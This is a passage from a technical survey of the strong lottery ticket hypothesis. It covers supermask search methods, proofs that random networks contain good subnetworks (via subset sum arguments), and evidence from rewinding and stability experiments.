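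In these tests the network was told which task each image came from. Wortsman and colleagues also found a way to infer the task. They blend all the masks in equal proportions, pass an image through the blended network, and choose the mask whose share, if increased, would most reduce the uncertainty of the output. The method could pick out the right mask from a single image even after the network had learned 2,500 tasks, each using MNIST digits with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. After 250 such tasks, average accuracy was 94.91%. Two standard methods for reducing forgetting scored 33.88% and 29.31% after only ten. The inference is less reliable on harder and more varied problems, where a mask for the wrong task can produce a confident answer.

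This experiment closely matches the idea of a repertoire, because it uses the same random weights for all 2,500 tasks, each a different shuffling of the pixels. The weights therefore can't be specially suited to any one shuffling.

### Masks that can flip signs

Koster, Grothe and Rettinger (2022), in *Signing the Supermask*, let each mask entry be −1, 0 or 1, so the mask could reverse a weight's sign as well as delete it. They started from signed constants and averaged the results on small networks over 50 runs:

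| Network | Weights kept | Accuracy, signed supermask | Accuracy, trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 (MNIST) | 3.8% | 97.5% | 97.4% |
| Conv-2 (CIFAR-10) | 0.6% | 68.4% | 68.8% |
| Conv-4 (CIFAR-10) | 2.9% | 77.4% | 74.5% |
| Conv-6 (CIFAR-10) | 2.4% | 79.2% | 75.9% |
| Conv-8 (CIFAR-10) | 1.2% | 80.9% | 76.2% |

The trained networks in this comparison tended to memorize their training images, so Koster and colleagues stopped training them early. The comparison would probably be less favorable to masks if the trained networks had used standard remedies such as dropout. Even so, it's remarkable that the masked Conv-2 nearly matched its trained counterpart using only 0.6% of its weights.

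The result is weaker evidence for selection than it looks. If every weight in a layer starts as c or −c, and the mask can multiply it by −1, 0 or 1, then every weight can end up as −c, 0 or c whatever its starting sign, so the same subnetworks are available for every random draw. Initialization sets only the size c, and the search determines the rest. This amounts to training a network whose weights can take only three values, and Koster and colleagues acknowledge the similarity to existing "ternary" networks. An ordinary supermask can't change a weight's sign, so it still depends on the random draw.

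### Better ways to search

To use edge-popup, someone must choose in advance how many weights to keep in each layer. Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Scoring*, argue that this choice is the main obstacle to finding good masks. Even a network with weight matrices of 200, 600 and 150 entries allows 201 × 601 × 151 combinations of these numbers, or more than 18 million. When they tested edge-popup with many settings on FashionMNIST, a collection of small grayscale pictures of clothing in ten categories, accuracy ranged from 18.6% to 84.4%.

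To fix this, they add a dummy score for every real one. The dummies correspond to connections with a weight of zero, so keeping one has no effect on the output. The algorithm always keeps the top half of the combined list, so the layer is denser when more real connections score above the dummies. In an ablation, the method worked almost as well when the dummy scores never changed (79.9% accuracy against 80.3%), which suggests that they mainly set a threshold for keeping real connections.

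In one comparison, Christopherson and colleagues set both methods to remove 90% of the weights. Double-scoring reached 82.7% accuracy and edge-popup 77.7%, but double-scoring had removed only 81.3% of the weights. When it did remove 90%, its accuracy was 78.0%, almost the same as edge-popup's. The main benefit of double-scoring is therefore that it doesn't require a search for a good setting.

In their experiments, SNIP and GraSP, two methods that choose a mask from gradients at initialization, produced subnetworks whose accuracy was near chance before their weights were trained and above 83% afterward. The double-scoring subnetwork started at 82.5%, and training its weights raised that only to 83.4%. A method that finds subnetworks that train well therefore doesn't necessarily find ones that classify well without training.

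Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, replaced edge-popup's hard threshold with a gate on each weight that can take any value from 0 to 1. During the search, each gate's value is a learned number plus random noise, clipped to the range 0 to 1. The loss penalizes the expected number of open gates. At the end, the method removes the noise and keeps the weights whose learned numbers are positive. Because the gates are continuous, the method can use real gradients instead of the straight-through estimate.

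On CIFAR-10, a random Wide ResNet-50 reached 88% accuracy after this method removed 90.5% of its weights. Tsayag and Lindenbaum report the same accuracy for edge-popup with only 50% removed. On MNIST, their method reached 96% with LeNet-300-100. The edge-popup variant they compared it with reached 85%, and Zhou and colleagues had reported 98.0% for the same network in 2019.

Searches don't always succeed, even on small problems. *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms* (2025) ran edge-popup with 25 random seeds per configuration. The average accuracy of edge-popup was noticeably below that of ordinary training on every dataset, and in one two-class case no run did better than guessing. A failed search doesn't show that the network lacks a good subnetwork. Settling that requires a proof, and several proofs now exist for large enough random networks.

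### Random transformers

The transformer is the architecture behind modern language models. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) looked for supermasks that would let randomly weighted transformers translate between German and English. They used the same random weights in every layer, with a different mask for each layer. This worked about as well as giving each layer its own random weights.

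BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with human translations. When all the weights were random, including the embeddings that turn words into numbers, the best subnetworks scored 29.45 on IWSLT14 and 17.29 on WMT14, a larger dataset. Trained transformers scored 34.66 and 27.51, so the untrained subnetworks reached about 85% of the trained score on IWSLT14 and 63% on WMT14.

Shen and colleagues narrowed these gaps by using embeddings from trained models and making the random layers wider:

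| Model | IWSLT14 | WMT14 |
|---|---|---|
| Random layers and random embeddings | 29.45 | 17.29 |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | 30.95 | 20.35 |
| Random layers of twice the width, trained embeddings | 34.14 | 25.24 |
| Fully trained transformer of normal width | 34.66 | 27.51 |

The subnetworks in the third row reached 98% and 92% of the trained scores, but their embeddings came from transformers already trained on the same translation tasks. Their random layers were also twice as wide as those of the trained model they were compared with.

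Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern on two tests of language understanding. In one, the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and in the other, whether one sentence follows from another. Masked random versions of the language model RoBERTa, again with trained embeddings, reached 79% and 91% of the trained model's accuracy. They did best with 70% of the weights kept, whereas 50% was best for translation.

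Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, applied edge-popup to random versions of GPT-2, an early language model, in three sizes. They measured the loss on WikiText-103, a large collection of Wikipedia text. A transformer compares two sets of numbers, "queries" and "keys", to determine which earlier words to attend to. Otsuka and colleagues made the random weights that produce these numbers about 2.8 times as large as usual, a factor taken from their proof that random attention layers contain good subnetworks. Here too, the scale of the random weights mattered. The larger weights lowered the loss toward that of trained models, and the best factor was close to 2.8 in all three sizes.

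The gap between untrained subnetworks and trained models is clearer in vision transformers. Tsayag and Lindenbaum removed half of the weights from an untrained Swin-T and found a subnetwork with 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the fully trained model reached 87.26%. In ViT-base, they removed 90% of the weights and reached 76%.

### Where trained weights still lead

Masks do best when the random network is much larger than the task requires. Koster and colleagues saw this in ResNet-20, a deep but narrow network with about 250,000 weights. On CIFAR-10, its signed supermask reached 81.7% accuracy, while training reached 84.9%. Tripling the width of the random network raised the masked version to 84.9% too, with about 92,000 weights kept. But a trained network of triple width reached 87.3%, so training still did better at equal width.

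The gap was larger on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories rather than 10. A signed supermask reached 60.0% accuracy on ResNet-56, against 68.0% for trained weights, and 46.4% on the deeper ResNet-110, against 62.7%. Part of the gap came from batch normalization, which rescales and shifts the signals between layers. Koster and colleagues had frozen its settings along with the weights. Training those settings raised accuracy to 64.2% on ResNet-56 and 53.7% on ResNet-110, both still below full training.

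López García-Arias, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden-Fold Networks*, came closer on CIFAR-100 with a larger network. They "folded" a random ResNet-50 by making blocks of the same shape share one set of weights and one mask, and passing the signal through them repeatedly. They also trained separate batch normalization settings for each repetition. This network reached 77.21% accuracy, compared with 78.01% for an ordinary trained ResNet-50, and took up 1.95 megabytes instead of 94.82. On ImageNet, a folded ResNet-200 only matched a trained ResNet-34 and was less accurate than a trained ResNet-50. Some of that gap may come from stopping the search too soon, because the loss was still falling slowly when the runs ended, and another 100 passes through the data consistently improved the masks.

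## Proofs that random networks contain good subnetworks

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, were the first to prove that a large enough random network contains an untrained subnetwork close to any given smaller network. Their proof required an enormous random network. Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SUBSETSUM*, proved that a random network twice as deep as the smaller network and wider by a logarithmic factor is enough. Both proofs show that a suitable mask exists, but they involve no training data and give no procedure for finding the mask.

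### The theorem

The smaller network, called the target, has l layers of d neurons each, uses ReLU, and has no biases (constants added to a neuron's sum). Each of its weight matrices has spectral norm at most 1, so no layer can increase the Euclidean length of the vector it receives. The random network's weights are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Pensia and colleagues proved the following theorem for this case.

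Take a random network with 2l layers, whose layers alternate between C × d × log(d²l / min{ε, δ}) neurons and d neurons. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every target f there is a mask m such that, for every input x of length at most 1,

‖f(x) − g_m(x)‖ < ε,

where g_m is the random network after masking. Here ε is the error allowed, δ is the chance of an unlucky draw, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the target. The theorem doesn't give its value.

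The theorem puts "for every target" after the probability, so a single successful draw of the random weights works for all targets of that shape, each with its own mask. Malach and colleagues fixed the target before drawing the weights, so their theorem does not rule out that every draw fails for some target.

The error is the largest difference between the two networks' outputs over all allowed inputs, a stricter measure than average error on a set of images. If the target's top score for an image leads the runner-up by more than 2ε, the subnetwork must give the same answer. The limit on input length is necessary because multiplying the input to ReLU networks without biases by ten also multiplies their outputs, and therefore the error, by ten.

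Uniform weights are convenient, but the proofs also work for any distribution that "contains" a uniform one, meaning that some fixed share of its draws behave like uniform draws from an interval around zero. The normal distribution meets this condition. *A General Framework For Proving The Equivariant Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2022) uses the same condition to cover other initializations. The signed constants that worked so well in the experiments do not meet it and needed separate proofs.

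### One random weight near each target weight

Malach and colleagues used the most direct method: draw so many random weights that, for each weight in the target, one happens to be close to it. Suppose the target multiplies an input x by a positive number α. In the random network, x reaches the output through k hidden neurons, each with an incoming weight w and an outgoing weight u. A hidden neuron is useful if w is within ε of α and u is within ε of 1, because it then passes on roughly αx. A random neuron meets both conditions with probability at least ε²/4.

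That neuron is silent when x is negative, so a second neuron must cover negative inputs, with w near −α and u near −1. The chance that none of the k neurons can fill the first role is at most

(1 − ε²/4)^k ≤ e^(−kε²/4),

and the same holds for the second role. Choosing k ≥ (4/ε²) × log(2/δ) therefore brings the total chance of failure below δ, and the error is then at most 2ε. For an error of 0.02 and a 99% chance of success, this formula calls for about 212,000 hidden neurons to imitate one weight. The mask keeps two of them.

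A neuron with d inputs requires even more hidden neurons. The errors from its inputs add up, so each has to be d times smaller, and the bound on the number of hidden neurons grows roughly as d³/ε². Pensia and colleagues put the width needed when the argument is extended to many neurons and l layers at about d⁵l²/ε², leaving out logarithmic factors. When d is 100, d⁵ alone is ten billion. Malach and colleagues reduced the dependence on the number of inputs by assuming that each neuron in the target's first layer has only a few nonzero weights, but the bound remained polynomial.

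The first proof showed that good subnetworks exist in principle, but it couldn't explain why edge-popup experiments had found them in random networks of ordinary size, only about three times as large as the subnetworks.

### Adding up random weights

The proof leaves nearly all of its random weights unused. Pensia and colleagues noticed that a mask can keep several hidden neurons at once, so that their contributions add up. They then needed to know how many random numbers it takes for some subset of them to sum to roughly the target value. This is the random subset sum problem, which George Lueker had solved in 1998 for reasons unrelated to neural networks.

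Take the six numbers 0.81, −0.62, 0.29, −0.13, 0.54 and −0.48, and a target of 0.37. The closest single number is 0.29, which misses by 0.08. The six numbers have 64 subsets, counting the empty one, and the best of these miss by only 0.02:

- 0.29 + 0.54 − 0.48 = 0.35
- 0.81 + 0.29 − 0.62 − 0.13 = 0.35

These two subsets come equally close to the target, although 0.29 is the only number they share. Three more subsets, one of which uses all six numbers, miss it by 0.04. Even in a set this small, quite different masks can approximate the target almost equally well.

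The 64 sums lie between −1.23 and 1.64, with an average gap of about 0.05. A seventh number would double the number of subsets to 128 but widen the range much less, so the gaps would shrink by close to half. Twenty numbers have more than a million subsets. If each extra number roughly halves the error, the amount of numbers needed for an error of ε should grow like log(1/ε).

This counting argument isn't yet a proof. Subsets overlap, so their sums are not independent and might bunch together, leaving gaps. Lueker proved that if n is at least C × log(2 / min{ε, δ}) and the n numbers are uniform between −1 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every value from −0.5 to 0.5 is within ε of some subset's sum.

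Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets*, work through a version of the proof for whole numbers that makes the reason visible. After t draws, mark every value between −M and M that some subset can already reach within the tolerance. When a new number X arrives, a value z gains a mark if z − X had one, because adding X to the old subset now reaches z. The marked region therefore gets a shifted copy of itself with every draw. If v values have marks, the expected number after the next draw is at least

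v + (v/4) × (1 − v/(2M)).

When few values are marked, the marked portion grows by almost a quarter of its current size per draw on average, and it still grows by about an eighth when half are marked. Because this growth compounds, half the range is marked after a logarithmic number of draws. The unmarked portion then shrinks by a constant factor per draw, so nearly the whole range is marked after another logarithmic number of draws.

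This approach needs far fewer random numbers than the first proof. With uniform draws, it takes about 460 to have a 99% chance that at least one falls within 0.01 of a given value, and about 46,000 for 0.0001. In an experiment with an error of 0.01, Pensia and colleagues allowed about 21 random numbers per target weight, using the rule 3 × log₂(1/ε), where ε is the error. The same rule gives about 40 for an error of 0.0001.

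### From one weight to a whole network

A sum of random numbers can stand in for a weight, but ReLU gets in the way, since a hidden neuron responds to only one sign of x. Like Malach and colleagues, Pensia and colleagues get around this with the identity

wx = σ(wx) − σ(−wx),

where σ is ReLU. For positive x and w the second term is zero, and for negative x the first is. Their construction approximates the two terms with separate groups of hidden neurons:

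1. In the first group, remove every neuron whose incoming weight a is negative. The rest are silent for negative x. For positive x, a neuron with outgoing weight b adds b × a × x to the output.
2. Keep a subset of these neurons whose products b × a sum to about w.
3. In the second group, remove every neuron whose incoming weight is positive, so that the rest respond only to negative x.
4. Keep a subset of these whose products also sum to about w.

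Suppose the six numbers above are the products in the first group and w is 0.37. Then either of the two best subsets gives an output of 0.35 at x = 1. At x = −1 the first group outputs zero, so the second group has to supply the −0.37.

The numbers to be summed are now products of two uniform draws, so they are concentrated near zero. Their density at z is ½ log(1/|z|). This density is at least about 0.35 between −½ and ½, so roughly 35% of the products behave like uniform draws from that interval. Lueker's theorem therefore still applies, but with a larger constant.

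A target neuron with d inputs needs d of these blocks. The mask cuts connections in the lower random layer so that each block receives only one input. Each block must have an error of at most ε/d, which takes about log(d/ε) hidden neurons, for a total of about d × log(d/ε).

A layer of d target neurons needs about as many hidden neurons as a single target neuron, because all the output neurons can use the same blocks. Each output neuron has its own randomly weighted connections from the hidden neurons, so the construction can select a different subset for each. This is why it selects subsets only in the upper of the two layers. All d² subset sums must succeed together, but this only increases the quantity inside the logarithm.

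Two random layers thus replace each target layer, which doubles the depth. Even if each pair of layers has an error of at most ε/(2l), the errors can accumulate across layers. The condition on spectral norms limits this accumulation by ensuring that no target layer magnifies errors in its input. The total error is at most (1 + ε/(2l))^l − 1, which is less than ε.

Pensia and colleagues tried the method on a trained MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons and about 397,000 weights. They replaced each weight with the sum of a subset of random numbers, chosen by a standard optimization program. The copy had the same test accuracy as the original, 97.19%. It used about 3.7 million random numbers, or about nine for each weight, and the computation took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores.

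*On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Natale, Ferré and colleagues, 2024) reports that Rebekka Burkholz showed in 2022 that l + 1 layers are enough instead of 2l, if the random network may be larger still, and that the argument extends to many activation functions besides ReLU. The proof saves layers by having the subnetwork compute several copies of each layer's output. The next layer can then take its subset sums over these copies, without an extra random layer in between.

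### Why the logarithm is necessary

Pensia and colleagues also proved, by counting masks, that no choice of mask could remove the logarithmic factor from a two-layer network. A random network with d inputs, s hidden neurons and d outputs has 2sd weights and therefore at most 2^(2sd) subnetworks.

Now consider the functions that multiply the input by a d × d matrix with spectral norm at most 1. Among these matrices there is a collection of at least (1/(2ε))^(d²) in which every pair lies more than 2ε apart. No subnetwork can be within ε of two members of the collection, since those two would then lie within 2ε of each other. To reach each member with a probability of at least one half, the random network needs at least half as many subnetworks as there are matrices. This gives a minimum width of about

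s ≥ (d/2) × log₂(1/(2ε)).

With 100 inputs and an error of 0.01, s has to be at least about 282. The bound holds for every distribution of the random weights, so a better initialization can't lower it.

This lower bound matches the theorem in its dependence on ε and, up to logarithmic terms, on d. For deep networks, the same counting argument shows only that the total number of weights must be at least of order d² × log(1/ε), regardless of the number of layers. The argument doesn't account for all the ways layers can combine, and Pensia and colleagues describe their bound as tight only when the depth is constant.

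### Removing whole neurons

All of these proofs rely on deleting individual connections. This does little to speed up a network on ordinary hardware, because the zeros are scattered through the weight matrices. Removing whole neurons leaves smaller matrices that run faster, but it is a much weaker operation.

Malach and colleagues showed this by comparing neuron removal with a "random features" model, a two-layer network whose hidden weights stay random while training adjusts only the output weights. They proved that the two are equally powerful, up to an overall scaling of the output and a polynomial difference in size. One direction is easy because a network with some neurons removed is a random features model in which some output weights are zero. To prove the other direction, they treat a very wide random network as many narrower ones side by side. They calculate the ideal output weights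 for each narrow network and remove every neuron whose random output weight isn't close to the ideal one. The average over all the narrow networks then approximates the trained random features model.

Removing neurons from a wide enough random network can make it classify any finite training set correctly, subject to a standard technical condition. The width needed depends on how many examples there are and how hard they are to tell apart. However, Yehudai and Shamir proved in 2019 that random features can't approximate even a single ReLU neuron for normally distributed inputs, unless the number of features or the size of the output weights grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Malach and colleagues concluded that neuron removal has the same limitation.

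In *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning*, Ferré, Giroire and colleagues (2026) noted that the 2019 proof allows the target neuron a very large bias, of order d⁴, so the difficulty might come from the bias. They removed all the biases and asked how many hidden neurons a random two-layer network needs before deleting some of them can leave a good approximation of one ReLU neuron. When the output weights are all 1, the network needs at least on the order of d/ε hidden neurons, unless d/ε is already exponential in d. When the output weights are also random, it needs at least √d × log(d)/ε. If individual weights can be removed instead, about d × log(d/ε) hidden neurons are enough.

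Their proof tracks the kinks in the function, where its slope changes. A ReLU neuron creates a kink where it switches on, and the target has exactly one kink along suitably chosen lines of inputs. Every neuron that the mask keeps adds its own kink. One of these must fall within about ε of the target's kink, and the rest must cancel one another. Removing weights is more flexible because it can change which inputs a hidden neuron responds to, and so move its kink.

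How the bounds depend on ε matters most in deep networks, where each layer must be more accurate than the network as a whole. Reducing the error by a factor of 1,000 multiplies the bound for neuron removal by 1,000. With weight removal, each halving of the error adds a fixed number of hidden neurons per input, and a 1,000-fold reduction takes about ten halvings. Ferré and colleagues conclude that neuron removal isn't a workable way to obtain strong tickets in deep networks.

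Convolutional networks allow intermediate options, such as removing whole blocks of a filter. A subset of random blocks then has to add up to a target block in every entry at once, which is a subset sum problem for vectors. *Polynomially Over-Parameterized Convolutional Neural Networks Contain Structured Strong Winning Lottery Tickets* (2023) proved that this is possible for some kinds of structured removal and that the random network needs to be larger only by a polynomial factor.

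### How sparse the subnetwork is

In the theorem Malach and colleagues proved in 2020, the random network is gigantic, but the subnetwork is only about the size of the target. The theorem Pensia and colleagues proved the same year needs a far smaller random network, but the mask keeps a fixed share of it, so both the random network and the subnetwork are larger than the target by a logarithmic factor. Their MNIST experiment, for example, used nine random numbers per weight. A subnetwork larger than the target is awkward for the lottery ticket idea, since the original point was that the ticket is small.

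Natale and colleagues filled in the range between the two. They studied a version of the subset sum problem in which the subset must have exactly k of the n numbers. There are roughly 2^(n × H(k/n)) subsets of that size, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

is the binary entropy. It equals 1 when p is one half and falls toward zero as p does. Fewer allowed subsets mean more draws, and Natale and colleagues proved that n must be about log₂(k/ε) / H(k/n) for a given target value to be within reach with constant probability. Demanding that all targets be within reach at once, with high probability, costs them another logarithmic factor.

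Applied to networks, the simplified form of their bound makes the size of the random network proportional to 1/H(γ) for a fixed accuracy, where γ is the share of weights the mask keeps. Some values show how the trade works:

| Share of weights kept | Size of the random network | Size of the subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 0.21 |
| 1% | 12.4 | 0.12 |

The sizes are relative to the random network in the first row. Going from 50% to 10% requires a random network about twice as large but shrinks the subnetwork by more than half. Going from 10% to 1% requires a random network almost six times larger again and shrinks the subnetwork much less. Natale and colleagues also proved a lower bound that matches their upper bound except for the extra logarithmic factor, so no other construction can improve on this tradeoff by much.

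### Weights with limited precision

Lueker's theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers store weights with a limited number of bits. The difference is greatest for signed constants, where every weight is c or −c. Each path through a hidden neuron then contributes c² or −c², so any sum of paths is a multiple of c². Approximating an arbitrary weight to within ε therefore requires a c² of about ε or less and up to 1/ε paths.

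*Quantization vs Pruning* (Kumar and Natale, 2025) summarizes two earlier theorems about networks with binary weights that reflect this. In the 2021 theorem, the width grows in proportion to 1/ε. In the 2022 theorem, it grows only as a power of a logarithm, but the random network must also be deeper than the target by a logarithmic factor. These results give some theoretical support to the experiments with signed constants, though for networks of a different shape.

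Kumar and Natale restrict the weights of both the target network and the random network to multiples of a small step δ, such as 1/256, and round the outputs of each layer to a fixed precision. Because the weights can take only finitely many values, a subnetwork can reproduce the target exactly. They proved that a random network with twice the target's depth and a width of about d × log(1/δ) is enough, and that no two-layer network with a width of smaller order is.

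The proof relies on a sharp transition in the related problem of splitting n random whole numbers between 1 and M into two groups whose sums differ by a given amount. The number of solutions is typically exponential when n is larger than log₂ M, but there are almost certainly none when n is smaller. For 16-bit numbers, the transition occurs at about n = 16.

This first exact result has a weak bound on the probability of failure. For each target weight, the bound shrinks only as the number of bits to the power −1/7, and the bound for the whole network multiplies this by the number of weights. Leaving constants aside, even a target with ten weights would need more than ten million bits of precision before the theorem guaranteed anything. In 2026, Kumar and colleagues used the argument about spreading marks to prove a version in which the probability of failure falls exponentially as the random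 network gets wider. Their theorem also allows for rounding and approximation at the same time, so exact copies of quantized networks and approximate copies of continuous ones are both limiting cases of it.

### Convolutional networks, symmetric networks and transformers

The original proofs cover only fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. Two papers in 2022 extended the subset sum argument to convolutional networks, as Natale and colleagues recount. This brought the theory closer to the ResNets used in the experiments.

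*A General Framework For Proving The Equivariant Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* then covered a larger family, equivariant networks. A network is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in a corresponding way, as when rotating a picture rotates the map of detected edges. Deleting single weights would usually destroy this property. The proof therefore writes each layer as a combination of equivariant building blocks and masks their coefficients, so every subnetwork is equivariant too. Ordinary convolutional networks are the special case in which the transformation is shifting the image. Natale and colleagues later added a sparsity guarantee for the whole family.

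Extending the proofs to transformers required a new idea. An attention layer computes its queries and keys with two separate matrices and then takes products between them. Masking a single random matrix can't reproduce an arbitrary matrix, because each entry can only keep its random value or become zero. Earlier proofs solved this problem by adding layers, but adding them inside the attention mechanism would change its structure.

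Otsuka and colleagues observed that the query and key matrices appear only as a product, so only that product has to be approximated. The random network's own query and key matrices can serve as the two random layers in the earlier proofs. The same argument works for the value and output matrices, which carry information from the attended words to the next layer. A random attention mechanism therefore contains a good approximation to any target mechanism with the same input size d, if its hidden dimensions are about d × log(1/ε), with the number of attention heads and other quantities also inside the logarithm. The random network needs no extra attention layers, and the error bound doesn't grow with the length of the text.

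They tested this by building masks for a small attention mechanism that estimates how fast a point moves around a circle. The error fell as 0.8 × e^(−0.06n), where n is the hidden dimension, so adding about 38 dimensions reduced it tenfold.

The theorem extends to complete transformers, but only those without normalization layers, and practical language models have these layers. The required width also contains terms that can grow with the square of the number of blocks, so for deep models the guarantee may require a much wider random network.

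### Finding the mask

These proofs all start from the target network's weights and work backward to a mask, but someone with a new task doesn't have those weights. Kumar and colleagues call the target network "merely a proof artifact" and note that identifying it is NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast (polynomial-time) algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has found such an algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists.

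Once the target network is known, building the mask is slow but feasible, even though the subset sum problem is NP-complete. Each target weight has only about C × log₂(1/ε) random numbers to choose from, which have about (1/ε)^C subsets. With the values from the MNIST experiment, that is between one and two million subsets, few enough to try them all. Pensia and colleagues built the mask in less than a day.

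Finding a good mask from data alone can be computationally hard, even when one exists. Malach and colleagues derived this from earlier results on learning. They proved that for any two-layer target network, a random three-layer network contains a subnetwork that approximates it. An efficient algorithm that always found the best mask in the three-layer network would therefore also find a function about as good as the best two-layer network for any data. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can do that in general, so finding a mask for random weights has the same worst-case difficulty as training the weights.

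Malach and colleagues describe a polynomial-time method for choosing which neurons to remove. It divides a wide two-layer random network into groups of neurons, trains the output weights of each group, and keeps the neurons whose random output weights are close to the trained ones. They call it "very naive", and it shows how much these constructions depend on having a trained solution to copy.

A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy in typical cases. Training a network is also NP-hard in general, yet SGD usually succeeds. Edge-popup and its successors find good masks for ordinary image collections, but no one has proved that such methods succeed reliably. The size of the random network alone doesn't predict how well a search will do. When Pensia and colleagues ran edge-popup on networks with about the same number of weights, arranged differently, its accuracy varied with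 the arrangement.

A poor result may only mean that the search failed, so Fischer and Burkholz planted good sparse subnetworks in large random networks and checked whether search algorithms could find them. Natale and colleagues report that the results suggest very sparse solutions usually exist for common tasks, but the algorithms fail to find them.

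## Rewinding and stability as evidence that weights must be built

Frankle and Carbin found winning tickets in small networks, but in two deeper ones they succeeded only after changing the learning rate. When other researchers ran similar experiments on larger networks with standard settings, the original random weights gave almost no advantage. The best evidence for the construction view is that good subnetworks reappeared when researchers reset the surviving weights to their values from shortly after training began, which already reflect the labeled data.

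### Failures at larger scale

Liu and colleagues compared tickets with reinitialized copies on CIFAR-10 at two starting learning rates, 0.1 (the usual choice for these networks) and 0.01. These are their results after removing 80% of the weights in one shot:

| Network | Learning rate | Dense network | Original weights | New random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.1 | 93.76% | 93.74% | 93.72% |
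| VGG-16 | 0.01 | 92.69% | 92.75% | 92.07% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 93.48% | 91.83% | 91.69% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.01 | 91.06% | 90.92% | 89.71% |

The original weights helped only at the low learning rate, which made every network in the table less accurate. A ResNet-50 subnetwork with new random weights, trained at the usual rate, beat the "winning ticket" trained at the low rate. Liu and colleagues suggested that small steps may leave the trained weights fairly close to where they started, so the starting values still matter at the end.

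Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, pruned 50% to 98% of the weights from ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, and from a transformer trained to translate English into German. They took masks from networks pruned gradually during training, then trained the sparse networks from the start with either the original initial weights or new ones. Neither matched the gradually pruned networks. Doubling the training time helped the reinitialized networks but didn't close the gap. Gale and colleagues thought the likely reasons were the size of the models and the difficulty of the tasks. Their masks came from a single run in which removed weights could return, whereas Frankle and Carbin's IMP resets the weights after every round.

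*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* removed this difference by using IMP itself, pruning iteratively on the small datasets and in one shot on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy for subnetworks that start from step 0, with standard training settings:

| Network | Dense network | IMP mask, original weights | IMP mask, new random weights | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
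| LeNet (MNIST) | 98.3% | 98.2% | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 91.7% | 88.5% | 88.8% | 88.6% |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | 93.7% | 90.9% | 91.0% | 89.4% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 76.1% | 73.7% | 73.4% | 73.1% |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 78.1% | 75.7% | 75.5% | 75.2% |

Only LeNet had a winning ticket. In the four deeper networks, the subnetworks fell 2.4 to 3.2 points short of the dense network, and new random weights worked about as well as the original ones. A random mask did nearly as well, except in VGG-16, where it scored another 1.5 points lower.

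### Resetting to an early step instead of the first

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, suspected that high learning rates do their damage in the first steps of training, perhaps because a sparse network is especially sensitive to noise then. Their reason was that Frankle and Carbin had found tickets in deeper networks by using "warmup", which starts with a very low learning rate and raises it gradually. They therefore trained the dense network for k steps, saved its weights as θₖ, and ran IMP as before, except that each round reset the surviving weights to θₖ instead of the random θ₀ and trained them from step k to the end. This is called rewinding, and k = 0 gives the original IMP. Their revised hypothesis was that if the dense network reaches accuracy a in T steps, there is a step k far smaller than T, and a mask m that keeps only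 a small share of the weights, such that m ⊙ θₖ reaches at least a in no more than T − k further steps. Such a subnetwork is called a matching subnetwork. It is a winning ticket only if k = 0, because otherwise its starting weights are no longer random.

On ImageNet, ResNet-50 kept its accuracy with 80% of its weights removed when the remaining weights were rewound to epoch 6 of 90 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). When the weights were reset to step 0 or redrawn, the network lost accuracy after any amount of pruning. SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, needed rewinding to epoch 10 of 150, and its subnetworks couldn't learn at all if they were rewound too far. Accuracy also drops if the rewinding point is too late, probably because too few steps remain for the subnetwork to recover from pruning.

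Other researchers soon adopted the method. *One ticket to win them all* (2019) describes it as consistently giving better tickets and making warmup unnecessary. As *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) explains, a later variant called "learning rate rewinding" keeps the fully trained weights and restarts only the learning rate schedule.

### Comparing where two training runs end

To find out why rewinding works, Frankle and colleagues trained subnetworks alone and compared their final weights with those the same connections reached in the dense network, a comparison the commenter on the Alignment Forum had found missing from the original paper. For LeNet, the angle between the two sets of weights was 53° for a winning ticket and 84° for a randomly pruned network. For VGG-19 with standard settings, it was about 88° for both kinds of subnetwork, close to the 90° expected between unrelated directions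 in a space with so many dimensions. So LeNet's winning ticket reached roughly the weights it would have had in the dense network, while VGG-19's subnetwork reached nearly unrelated ones.

Angles and distances are hard to interpret, because networks with very different weights can compute the same function. The same four researchers therefore turned to a test based on errors, which they called instability analysis:

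1. Train a network to step k and make two copies.
2. Train both copies to the end with different "SGD noise", meaning different random orders of the data and different random alterations of the images.
3. Mix the two sets of final weights, W₁ and W₂, in varying proportions, and measure the error of each mixture.

If E is the share of wrong answers and α runs from 0 to 1, the instability is

max over α of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½ × (E(W₁) + E(W₂)).

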